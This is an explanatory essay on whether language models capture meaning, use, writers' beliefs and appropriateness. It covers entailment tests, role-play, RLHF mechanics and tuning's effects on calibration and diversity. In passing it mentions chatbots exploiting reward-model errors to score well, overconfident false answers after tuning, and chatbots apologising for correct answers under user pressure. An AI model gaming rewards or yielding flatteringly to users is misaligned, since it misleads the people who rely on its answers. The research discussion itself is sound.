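Saying "I promise I'll bring it back" commits the speaker in a way that saying "I'll probably bring it back" does not. This is a difference in both how people use the sentences and what the sentences mean. It shows in text, because "But you promised!" follows the first sentence far more often than the second. A network that predicts such replies well has to treat the two sentences differently, and so captures part of their meaning by modeling how people use them.

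Meaning and use don't overlap completely. People say "No rush" much more often than "There is no need for haste", though the two mean nearly the same, and nine in ten people in Varland name the wrong lake. A good predictor must track both of these facts about use, but neither is part of what the words mean. Conversely, if we sometimes explain a name by pointing to its bearer, some of what we explain never gets into text. The two answers therefore conflict only in cases like these. Elsewhere, the question is how much of meaning anyone could recover from frequencies alone.

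### Entailment from probabilities

Entailment is one relation of meaning between sentences. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) give a mathematical argument that anyone who knew the true probabilities of texts could work out which sentences entail which, provided the writers follow certain principles of conversation.

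The analysis begins with an unrealistically simple writer, who picks at random among the sentences he believes. A sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when such a writer is as likely to follow x with y as to repeat x. When x entails y, any beliefs that allow him to write x also allow him to write y, so writing x never rules out y.

Real people don't pick truths at random. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that they try to be informative without going on too long. The paper turns this into a formula for what a writer with beliefs w says next:

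p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

Here I is the information that y gives a reader who has already taken in x, c is the cost of producing y (its length, say), and α sets how much information counts against cost. If x entails y, a reader who has absorbed x learns nothing from y. The information is then zero and only the cost matters. The same is true when a writer repeats y straight after y. Writing $ for the end of the text, we get the test: x entails y if and only if

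p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

Each side compares going on to say y with stopping. In words, y is as pointless after x as it is after itself.

In an example with invented numbers, 40 per cent of texts stop after "I have two cats" and 0.4 per cent go on to "I have a cat", a ratio of 0.01. After "I have a cat", 30 per cent stop and 0.3 per cent repeat the sentence, which is also a ratio of 0.01. The ratios match, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In the other direction, 3 per cent of texts go on from "I have a cat" to "I have two cats", which adds information, and 30 per cent stop, so the ratio is 0.1. The ratio for repeating "I have two cats" is 0.01. These ratios differ, so "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats". Cosine similarity cannot show this difference, because it is the same in either order.

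Merrill and colleagues tried the test on an artificial language with seven expressions and three possible states of the world. Even a crude model based only on short runs of expressions gave scores much closer to the predicted value for entailing pairs than for other pairs.

The argument assumes that writers weigh information against cost as the formula describes, and that readers take in everything the first time, so that repetition is worthless. It also assumes that the probabilities are right, even for texts that hardly anyone would write, such as the same sentence twice in a row. This last assumption is hard to meet. By the paper's estimate, getting usable probabilities for four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the number in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many. A neural network can estimate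 the probability of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make those estimates accurate for texts that almost never occur.

The proof also has a gap. The two ratios average over writers with different beliefs, and according to a later erratum, they can also match for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

### The test on real models

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real LLMs, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They scored each pair by subtracting the logarithm of the right-hand ratio from the logarithm of the left-hand ratio. In theory, a score near zero means entailment, and a higher score means that y adds something.

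The scores separated entailing pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly. On all the general collections, higher scores went with entailment. The models therefore gave entailed sentences a higher probability as continuations, whereas the theory predicts a lower one. The pattern held when the researchers left out contradictions. It was stronger in models that predicted text better, and in one model tracked through training, it strengthened sharply after about a billion tokens. Sentences that depended on "and" or "or" and, for the most part, those about numbers behaved as the original theory predicts.

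To find out why, the researchers took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question site, and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. The rate ranged from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in one of the news collections. If writers avoided redundancy, it should be below one in ten thousand. Much of the redundancy was repetition, as when a customer who had found a lemon in his beer added that it was not an orange but a lemon. More than a third consisted of summaries and conclusions. For example, one reviewer complained at length about watery oysters and then wrote that he was fairly disappointed in the oysters.

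Writers might repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. Merrill and colleagues worked out how the test would change if this were the only cause, and the changed test still came out reversed. They think it's more likely that writers are explaining things. A conclusion is easier to understand after the reasons for it, and if this matters more to writers than saying something new, entailed sentences will become more likely. The idea is plausible but unfinished, since it doesn't account for "and" and "or". The researchers also admit that the models' errors could have reversed the result, whatever is in the corpus.

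The theorem gave an exact condition for entailment, but the models show only a tendency, and the researchers learned its direction from the data. Shared subject matter may also explain the tendency. A sentence entailed by a passage is usually about the same things as the passage, and a sentence on the same subject is a likely continuation whether or not it is entailed. Better models would also be better at predicting such continuations. However, the reversed test still worked on pairs that differ in small words like "all" and "some", where this explanation is less plausible. The results suggest that the probabilities of real LLMs carry information about entailment, mixed with the effects of people's habits of explaining and repeating themselves.

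### Norms and regularities

A philosopher could accept all of this and still deny that LLMs model use, on the ground that use involves norms. There are right and wrong ways to use a word, but frequencies show only what people do. If most borrowers in Tom's street returned tools late, "I promise I'll bring it back on Saturday" would still commit the speaker to Saturday. The 12 per cent of writers who follow "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" are making a mistake, but the frequencies show only that they are a minority.

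The objection draws on Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas. In Brandom's view, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, so others may ask her for reasons and hold her to what follows from her words. Shanahan makes the related point that the network itself has no means of checking its words against outside criteria, such as the agreement of other speakers.

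*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* recounts a distinction from a 1954 paper by Sellars that makes the objection more precise. Some steps in a language game are moves from one piece of language to another, such as inferring "I owe Tom a visit" from "I promised Tom a visit". Others are entries into language from the world, as when Tom sees the thing in Ana's hand and says "That's my drill", or exits from language into action, as when Ana says "I'll go now" and goes. The text used to train a base model contains examples of the moves, but only descriptions of the entries and exits.

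The best reply is that writing also records how people respond to mistakes: they correct each other, apologise, make excuses and argue about who was right. When someone names Sydney as Australia's capital, a common response is "Actually, it's Canberra", but people rarely correct "Canberra" to "Sydney". A network that has learned this difference models the mistake as a mistake, at least in the sense that it predicts how people will treat it. It can do this without being bound by the norm, just as an anthropologist can describe the rules of a marriage ceremony without taking part in one.

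Sellars partly supports the reply. He wanted to show that a creature can take part in a language game "because of the system" without another language for stating the rules. So a network would need states that depend on the patterns the norms have produced, not an explicit list of the norms.

This reply is limited because corrections show only what people treat as correct, and people can be wrong about that too. In Varland, readers would "correct" the few who name Lake Tesk. Corrections are also a skewed sample, because readers write to newspapers to complain about "less" and "fewer", not to approve ordinary sentences. If correctness is just what a community is disposed to accept, a model of all its corrections, spoken and written, would capture it. If it is more than that, no record of behaviour would be enough, including the behaviour a child learns from. Which view is right is an old dispute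 about norms that LLMs don't settle.

*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* argues that conversation can supply the missing social side of language use. When people can object to what a chatbot says and ask what it meant, they and the chatbot can repair misunderstandings together. This is a reason to say that a chatbot takes part in some language games, but it doesn't apply to a base model, because nobody replies to its output.

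### Models of writers

The 2022 proof about entailment assumes that every text in a corpus comes from someone with particular beliefs, and that the probability of a text is an average over everyone who might have written it. In one of the paper's examples, "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago" is more likely to come from a legendary Viking than from somebody reviewing a coffee maker. Knowing which of them was writing would make the next sentence much easier to predict.

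Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that LLMs sometimes infer from a text, partially and approximately, the beliefs, desires and intentions of its likely author, and that these inferred states then affect what the model predicts. The network models how other people's intentions lead to text, without needing intentions of its own.

He tested the idea on an invented encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe all of both, including the statements that contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, and nothing in it identifies the author.

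Information about who is writing improves prediction. Suppose the two sets are equally long and don't overlap, and that half of all statements in the encyclopaedia come from A. An author who believes only A is twice as likely to produce any given A statement as one who believes everything, because the second author has twice as many statements to choose from. After one statement from A, the chance that the author believes only A is therefore 2/3, and after five in a row it is 32/33. The chance that the next statement also comes from A is then more than 98 per cent, up from a half.

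Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier could then identify which kind of author had written an unseen article with 98 per cent accuracy, using the network's internal state at the fifth token. If each statement is one token, that is about the best accuracy possible, since an author who believes everything will pick five statements from the same set one time in sixteen. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A authors, it wrote like an A author 89 per cent of the time. The network's articles as a whole did not express one coherent set of beliefs, but it could imitate individual authors who had one.

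Evidence from natural text is patchier. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The neuron predicted this with 92 per cent accuracy, though the network was trained without star ratings, and fixing the neuron's value made the network generate praise or complaints, depending on the value. In another study, researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to register as empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out.

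A third experiment used questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions.

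It is less clear that these networks represent people's states of mind. A reviewer paid by the manufacturer to praise a bad kettle writes much the same words as a happy customer. Distinguishing the two would help a network predict text only if their reviews continued differently, just as distinguishing boards with the same legal moves did not help the Othello networks predict the next move. The neuron may track the attitude a text expresses, regardless of who holds it. The beaker is part of the situation described, not of the author's state of mind. And Professor Smith may only mark a kind of document in which answers tend to be right.

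Andreas claims only that language models represent narrow aspects of belief and intention, and his paper opens with a sample in which GPT-3 contradicts itself. It wrote that someone never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then explained that her mother had always made it for her as a child. His successful samples, such as one in which a physicist and a layman expect different things of a falling bowling ball, come from the same version of GPT-3. OpenAI had already trained that version to follow instructions, so the samples are weak evidence about base models.

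#### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same flexibility in terms of the model's behavior. Given a script in which a helpful assistant answers questions, a base model continues playing the assistant. The corpus contains a great many other parts, such as the rejected lover and the computer that turns against its crew, and a conversation can drift into one of them without anyone intending it.

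The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor knows beforehand whom she is playing. Suppose a chatbot plays twenty questions and "thinks of" an object. The player gives up, and the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work the same way. At each point, a range of characters fits the conversation so far, and every new sentence narrows that range.

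On this view, a base model has no true voice beneath its roles, so a user who coaxes threats out of it hasn't discovered what it really wants. The view also explains some of the false statements models make. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state confidently that France are the champions, because it is playing a knowledgeable person living between the 2018 and 2022 tournaments.

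Unlike Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents any of these characters internally. They offer a way of describing behaviour, which would still apply if nothing inside the network turned out to correspond to a character, whereas Andreas's claim would then be false.

#### A refinement of "use"

Neither proposal is a fourth answer about what LLMs model. A fourth answer would need its own target, and training rewards a network for predicting writers' words, not for representing the writers accurately. Where knowing about the writer helps predict the words, a model of use has to include something about writers. In the Varland example, a network that recognises a hydrologist's prose should name Lake Tesk more often, which already follows from the view that LLMs model language use.

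The refinement still matters because it is also a claim about the inside of the network, which could be false even if language models do model language use.

Later evidence suggests that language models still model writers imperfectly. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems that play characters, reports that a simple prompt such as "You are now a British nobleman" works superficially, but that a stable personality and consistent behaviour are hard to guarantee. A network that tracked its character perfectly should identify him with more certainty as the conversation goes on, as Andreas's network could with its authors. However, the systems in the survey are mostly chatbots, which their developers have trained to sound like a particular character, and this training may interfere with playing another one.

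## What does human feedback change?

A base model prompted with "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" may add four more household questions instead of an answer. Training on human feedback makes the system more useful but also changes what its probabilities mean.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the three steps of its training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

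1. Hired contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those replies. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from users and some that the contractors made up.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model.
3. On about 31,000 prompts, the model from the first step wrote replies and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then made high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person judged these replies.

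The first step is still next-token prediction, but on a small corpus of contractors' writing. People's preferences enter at the second step and affect the chatbot at the third.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to help train and evaluate InstructGPT. It screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for the ability to spot potentially harmful output. The contractors had to work out what the user wanted from each prompt and skip prompts they couldn't understand. They also considered truthfulness and possible harm, but during training OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness first when these conflicted with it. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

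Contractors still preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller network can store far less, so most of its advantage must come from how it replies rather than from the information it stores. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. However, Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values in general.

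### From rankings to rewards

A ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons between pairs. To get scores from comparisons, OpenAI used a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, the probability that a contractor prefers a is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A reply whose reward is 1 point higher than the other's should win 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is 2 points higher should win 88 per cent.

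Training adjusts the reward model to reduce log (1 / P) for whichever reply the contractor preferred. This is the loss from next-token prediction, applied to choices instead of tokens, so the reward model learns to predict which reply people will pick. It does this moderately well. When the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, reward models correctly predicted the choices of a group they hadn't trained on 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for groups they had trained on.

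P depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves each P unchanged, so a reward of 2 means only that people would probably prefer the reply to one with a reward of 1, not that the reply is good. If contractors always preferred a to b, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two rewards grew, but it would never reach zero.

### Three replies about bread

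Suppose a model has learned to predict how people on a baking forum will answer the question "Why didn't my sourdough rise?" For simplicity, there are only three possible answers.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Same here, mine came out like a brick." | 50% | 0 | 18% | 4% |
| B: "Your starter was probably too weak." | 30% | 1 | 29% | 16% |
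| C: "Your starter was probably too weak. Feed it twice a day until it doubles, then try again." | 20% | 2 | 53% | 80% |

If training only maximised the average reward, the best model would give reply C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Even if the rewards captured people's preferences perfectly, the model would still put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, which is a problem if, for example, we want it to write more than one story.

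Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a whole reply, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The starting model gives it probability π₀(x), and the new model gives it π(x). E[r(x)] is the average reward of the new model's replies, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of ln (π(x) / π₀(x)) over the same replies. The developers choose β, which sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from the starting model. In InstructGPT, the starting model is a version of GPT-3 already trained on demonstrations.

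The probabilities that maximise J are

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. With β = 1, we multiply the three starting probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. These add up to 2.79, and dividing by that total gives 18, 29 and 53 per cent. With β = 0.5, moving away costs half as much, and C gets 80 per cent.

We can check that this is the best compromise by subtracting each reply's penalty from its reward. C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln (0.53 / 0.20), or 0.97, which leaves 1.03. A has no reward, but it has become less likely, so its penalty is negative and the result is also 1.03. The result for B is the same. Moving probability from one reply to another would therefore gain nothing. The value of J is also 1.03, compared with 0.70 for leaving the model unchanged and 0.39 for always giving reply C.

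The general proof takes one line. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which includes a version of it, notes that the result was already known. Substituting the formula for π* into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The trained model is worse at predicting what people on the forum write. If they go on writing as before, a model that keeps the original probabilities has an average loss of 1.49 bits. After training, the loss is 1.96 bits with β = 1 and 3.24 bits with β = 0.5. Half of them still write reply A, but the trained model gives it a probability of 18 per cent with β = 1 and 4 per cent with β = 0.5, so its probabilities are no longer forecasts of what people write.

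Many developers now leave out the separate reward model. If we take logarithms in the formula for π*, we can write the reward as β ln (π*(x) / π₀(x)) plus a term that is the same for all replies to a prompt. That term cancels when we compare two replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers put this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons.

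### An editor at the forum

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how probable it makes the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the starting model supplies the prior, the evidence is roughly that the reply is good, and exp(r(x) / β) takes the place of the probability of that evidence.

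Imagine an editor who deletes forum replies at random, but at a different rate for each reply. She keeps every copy of C, 37 per cent of the Bs and 14 per cent of the As. Out of a hundred replies, about 20 Cs, 11 Bs and 7 As remain, which is 53, 29 and 18 per cent. These are the probabilities we got with β = 1. With β = 0.5, she keeps only 14 per cent of the Bs and 2 per cent of the As. If she instead deleted all the As and nothing else, B and C would make up 60 and 40 per cent of the remaining replies, keeping their original 3:2 ratio. Korbak and colleagues illustrate this last point with a ban on swearing.

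On this reading, the trained model predicts a body of text that nobody has written. Shanahan suggested thinking of a network after feedback as if its training corpus had also contained many texts by the raters. That fits the demonstrations, which really are new texts. Reinforcement learning is more like the editor, because it changes the proportions of replies the model could already produce.

The Bayesian reading takes the reward as given, but the reward model is only an estimate, and a chatbot can find replies that score well because of the reward model's errors. The reading also treats exp(r(x) / β) as a measure of evidence. This is most natural when β is 1, because the ratio of the values for two replies then equals the Bradley–Terry odds that people prefer one to the other. Setting β to 0.5 squares that ratio, as though a second group of people had independently given the same verdict.

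The formula also describes the result of a perfect training run. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities, and developers usually stop before training has converged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. OpenAI also departed from the formula by mixing in more training on GPT-3's original kind of text, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translating French.

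Korbak and colleagues say they can't yet explain why, in experiments, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. So although the formula is a good guide to the direction in which feedback pushes a model, it doesn't reliably show how a particular chatbot has ended up behaving.

### More like people at what?

Training with human feedback can make a language model's answers more like people's, even though the model no longer forecasts what people write. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared human participants with three versions of GPT-3: the original, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained with human feedback. The tasks tested subject–verb agreement, judgements of whether sentences are acceptable, and knowledge of events. The version trained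 with feedback gave significantly more human-like answers and also made more human-like mistakes. Where its output was more uncertain, people's answers tended to vary more too.

Part of this may be due to knowing how to take a test, a skill Llama 3 may also have lacked when tested on the invented languages. But that skill explains a general improvement in answers better than it explains the similarity in mistakes and uncertainty, since a model could easily answer every question in the right format without that similarity.

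Researchers can test a language model against human reading times, without having it answer questions. People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict from the words before it. Researchers can therefore measure how much a model's surprisal at each word, the same log₂ (1 / q) as the prediction loss, improves an estimate of reading time based on the word's length and frequency. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) did this in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* for 26 models, including seven tuned to follow instructions. They used eye-tracking data for one collection of texts and, for another, how long readers took to press a key to see the next word. They also tried two measures of a model's uncertainty about the next word.

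In the paper's table, which compares each tuned model with its untuned relative, tuning improved the prediction of reading times in 15 of 34 comparisons and worsened it in the other 19. The two Falcon models, which learned from demonstrations without reinforcement learning, improved in 9 of their 12 comparisons, while the three Llama 2 chatbots, whose tuning included human feedback, improved in only 6 of 18. Human feedback may not explain this difference, because a version of GPT-3.5 trained only on demonstrations also got worse, and the model families differ in much besides the method of tuning.

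Kuribayashi and colleagues get a clearer result by taking into account how well each model predicts text. Among base models, those that predict text best are the worst at predicting reading times, perhaps because they anticipate words that would surprise a person. Tuning made the Llama 2 and Falcon models worse at predicting text, so if they followed the same trend, they should have become better at predicting reading times. But when the smallest Llama 2 model was tuned, its reading-time score fell from 10.3 to 9.0, while its perplexity (2 to the power of its average surprisal) rose from 76 to 153 on the eye-tracking texts. Four base models with perplexities between 150 and 166 scored between 9.5 and 11.0. In 32 of the 34 settings, tuned models scored below the trend for base models.

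So the two studies don't contradict each other. Contreras Kallens and colleagues examined answers, which feedback trains directly, while reading times depend on people's expectations about ordinary text. A chatbot can get better at giving the answers that people give while getting no better, and sometimes worse, at predicting the words that readers expect. In a small example of this, Kuribayashi and colleagues had to leave out the first word of each sentence because tuned models tended to predict something like "Sure, here is my answer".

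### Confident mistakes

Confident mistakes greatly increase a base model's prediction loss, but they lower a reward only if the person or program assigning it notices them. We should therefore expect further training with rewards to damage calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tuning harms calibration by comparing five base models with the versions their developers had tuned. The models answered 22,267 factual questions, and the researchers defined confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95 per cent confidence, and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061. Each tuned model gave 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between confidence and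 accuracy, averaged over ten levels of confidence, grew from 1.8 to 26.2 percentage points.

When the researchers drew ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, all ten repeated the same false name in 68 per cent of cases. Asking a tuned model the same question again is therefore a poor way to catch these errors.

Some of the effect depends on the format of the prompt. Tuned models normally receive a question inside a chat template, which marks the user's turn and the model's. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model and 637 after tuning, but only 108 when the tuned model received the same bare prompt as the base model. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed parameters, yet by this count only about 15 per cent of it remains in Llama without the template, compared with about 34 per cent in Qwen and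 51 per cent in Mistral. The template may matter so much because the models were tuned to answer differently inside it, in which case the parameters matter in both conditions. Even so, a user who could remove the template would avoid much of the overconfidence.

The study covers all of post-training, meaning everything developers did to the models after they had learned from the corpus, so its results can't show that human feedback caused all the errors. One experiment suggests that the comparisons contributed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a larger gap between two replies' scores always fits a unanimous preference better, and DPO turns that gap into a difference in the chatbot's own probabilities. When Huang and colleagues limited how far the gap could grow in Mistral 7B, confident errors fell by up to 35 per cent compared with ordinary DPO. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in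 Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions another cause from earlier research: reward models often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

Feedback may also make a model's confidence depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base version of Llama 2 with the chatbot that Meta trained from it using human feedback. The base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question. The chatbot's answers varied more when the researchers rephrased a question.

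### Less variety

If people liked three metaphors equally, the formula for π* would leave their proportions unchanged. Feedback reduces variety when the rewards differ, and a small difference can be enough. Suppose two metaphors start at 50 per cent each, and people choose the first 55 per cent of the time. Its reward is 0.2 higher than the second's, and with β = 0.1, its share rises to 88 per cent.

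In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They gave each version prompts from 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and contested opinions, and collected 16 replies to every prompt. They represented each reply by an embedding and measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

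| Line of models | Demonstrations | Comparisons (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons in writing before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which goes straight to reinforcement learning | | | −7 | 93% |

Imitating demonstrations reduced variety the most. Other LLMs had written the demonstrations, and the Think line learned from only two of those LLMs, which may be why it lost so much variety so early. The Instruct line lost another 23 points from training on comparisons, but other LLMs had judged some of those. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, and it used no KL penalty in the Think and Instruct lines. The study therefore gives little direct evidence about human feedback, but it gives a strong reason not to blame feedback for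 every loss of variety in a chatbot.

Losing diversity isn't always bad, since a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different ones. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, only 38 per cent of the drop in diversity remained on a set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions about format. The trade-off between diversity and quality is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories contained the equivalent of about 6.9 quite different ones, and those of the finished Think and Instruct models about 2.6. But an LLM acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time, and their vocabulary was also more varied.

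The best-known claim about lost variety is that different companies' chatbots give similar replies. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's replies to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated replies. Replies from different models were nearly as similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver.

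But replies to the same question have to be somewhat similar, since they share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of replies that answered the same question with clearly different ideas, and found that between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the weaver was a common image. Rivers appeared in 90 per cent of the replies they obtained from the original researchers and weaving in only 3 per cent, with many rarer images making up the rest.

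These similarities don't show what feedback contributed, because people wrote about the river of time long before chatbots, and a base model learns the cliché from them. The rarer images matter for whether developers can restore variety when a model is used. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at that stage alone can't restore it, but the main change the researchers tried was to stop the Think models from reasoning in writing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased the variety of replies, so at least some of that variety had become less likely without disappearing.

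### How much of the base model remains?

The formula gives a reason to expect the starting model to matter for a long time, because it multiplies that model's probabilities instead of replacing them. A reply that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. With β = 1, a reply that starts at one in a million needs a reward 13.8 higher to become as likely as one that started near certainty. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would have to prefer it to the other reply by a million to one.

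Feedback still has more than a superficial effect. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, though these were very rare in its further training, so it had learned something more general than which replies to give to particular prompts. Prompting alone doesn't undo the change either. When Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated their experiment with an explicit instruction to predict the next word, the tuned models still fell below the trend for base models.

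Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, followed the change as it happened. They used a theory of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. Suppose a friend has baked a terrible cake and asks how it tastes. You want to tell the truth, you want to be kind, and you may also want to come across as a person who is honest or kind. In the theory, the value of a remark is

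U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre,

where the three terms measure how well the remark informs the listener, how good it makes her feel, and how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that you want her to see in you. The weights ω measure how much each goal matters to the speaker, who chooses remarks with probabilities proportional to exp(αU). A higher α means that he picks the most valuable remark more consistently. People who want to be both honest and kind often call a one-star cake "not amazing".

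The researchers gave LLMs such scenes, with the speaker's true opinion in stars and eight possible remarks, and worked out which weights best explained the models' choices. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct, on two sets of preferences with two methods, DPO and PPO, making eight combinations. One set of preferences, from Anthropic, came from people and emphasised being helpful and harmless. The other, UltraFeedback, was synthetic and focused more on truthfulness and following instructions. They tested each model repeatedly during training.

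The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. As one would expect, UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing, and Anthropic's preference set led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen gave more weight to informing than Llama did whichever preferences and method the researchers used, and the gap between the two models generally persisted. In one exception, PPO brought all four models trained with it to a similar value, about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, for how much they projected honesty over kindness. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced.

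This is good evidence that a round of feedback shifts a model's habits without erasing its earlier ones, but it isn't quite evidence about base models. Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct had already been through their developers' post-training, so the lasting difference between them could come from that training as well as from their corpora. Each model also made only one pass through the new preference data, and longer training might have made them more alike.

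Murthy and colleagues cite related 2026 work by Brian Christian and colleagues, who traced biases in the values of reward models to the pretrained models that developers had built them from. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model in a similar way, starting from the demonstration-trained version of GPT-3 and replacing the part that outputs tokens with one that outputs a score. A base model's biases can therefore enter the formula for π* through both the starting probabilities and the reward.

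## Is a chatbot a model of which replies people find appropriate?

A base model's probabilities reflect what people have written. Feedback training makes them also reflect what people think of replies, which is the main reason for saying that a chatbot models appropriateness. Browning and LeCun write in *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms* that GPT-3 could go wrong only by producing a statistically unlikely response. With ChatGPT, they add, human evaluators also reinforced good responses, so its replies should be ones a person would judge appropriate, "if not the right thing, at least not offensive".

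They also explain why this is hard to model. A remark can be true but tactless, or right but in the wrong tone, and sometimes the only right course is silence. People manage because much of daily life follows loose scripts, such as the one for ordering a meal. Tourists can order by pointing, so the script consists more of social norms than of words.

Browning and LeCun object that chatbots conform to these norms without being bound by them. A person caught lying may lose friends or work, but a chatbot has no reputation to protect, and it may apologise for a correct answer if a user says it was wrong. This is a good reason to be careful about trusting chatbots, but a weaker reason to deny that they model norms, as the example of the anthropologist at the marriage ceremony showed.

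### A theory of appropriateness

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of appropriateness. They hold that communities construct it, mostly by approving of some behaviour and disapproving of other behaviour. They call both responses sanctions. To them, a behaviour is a norm when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws, while others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation.

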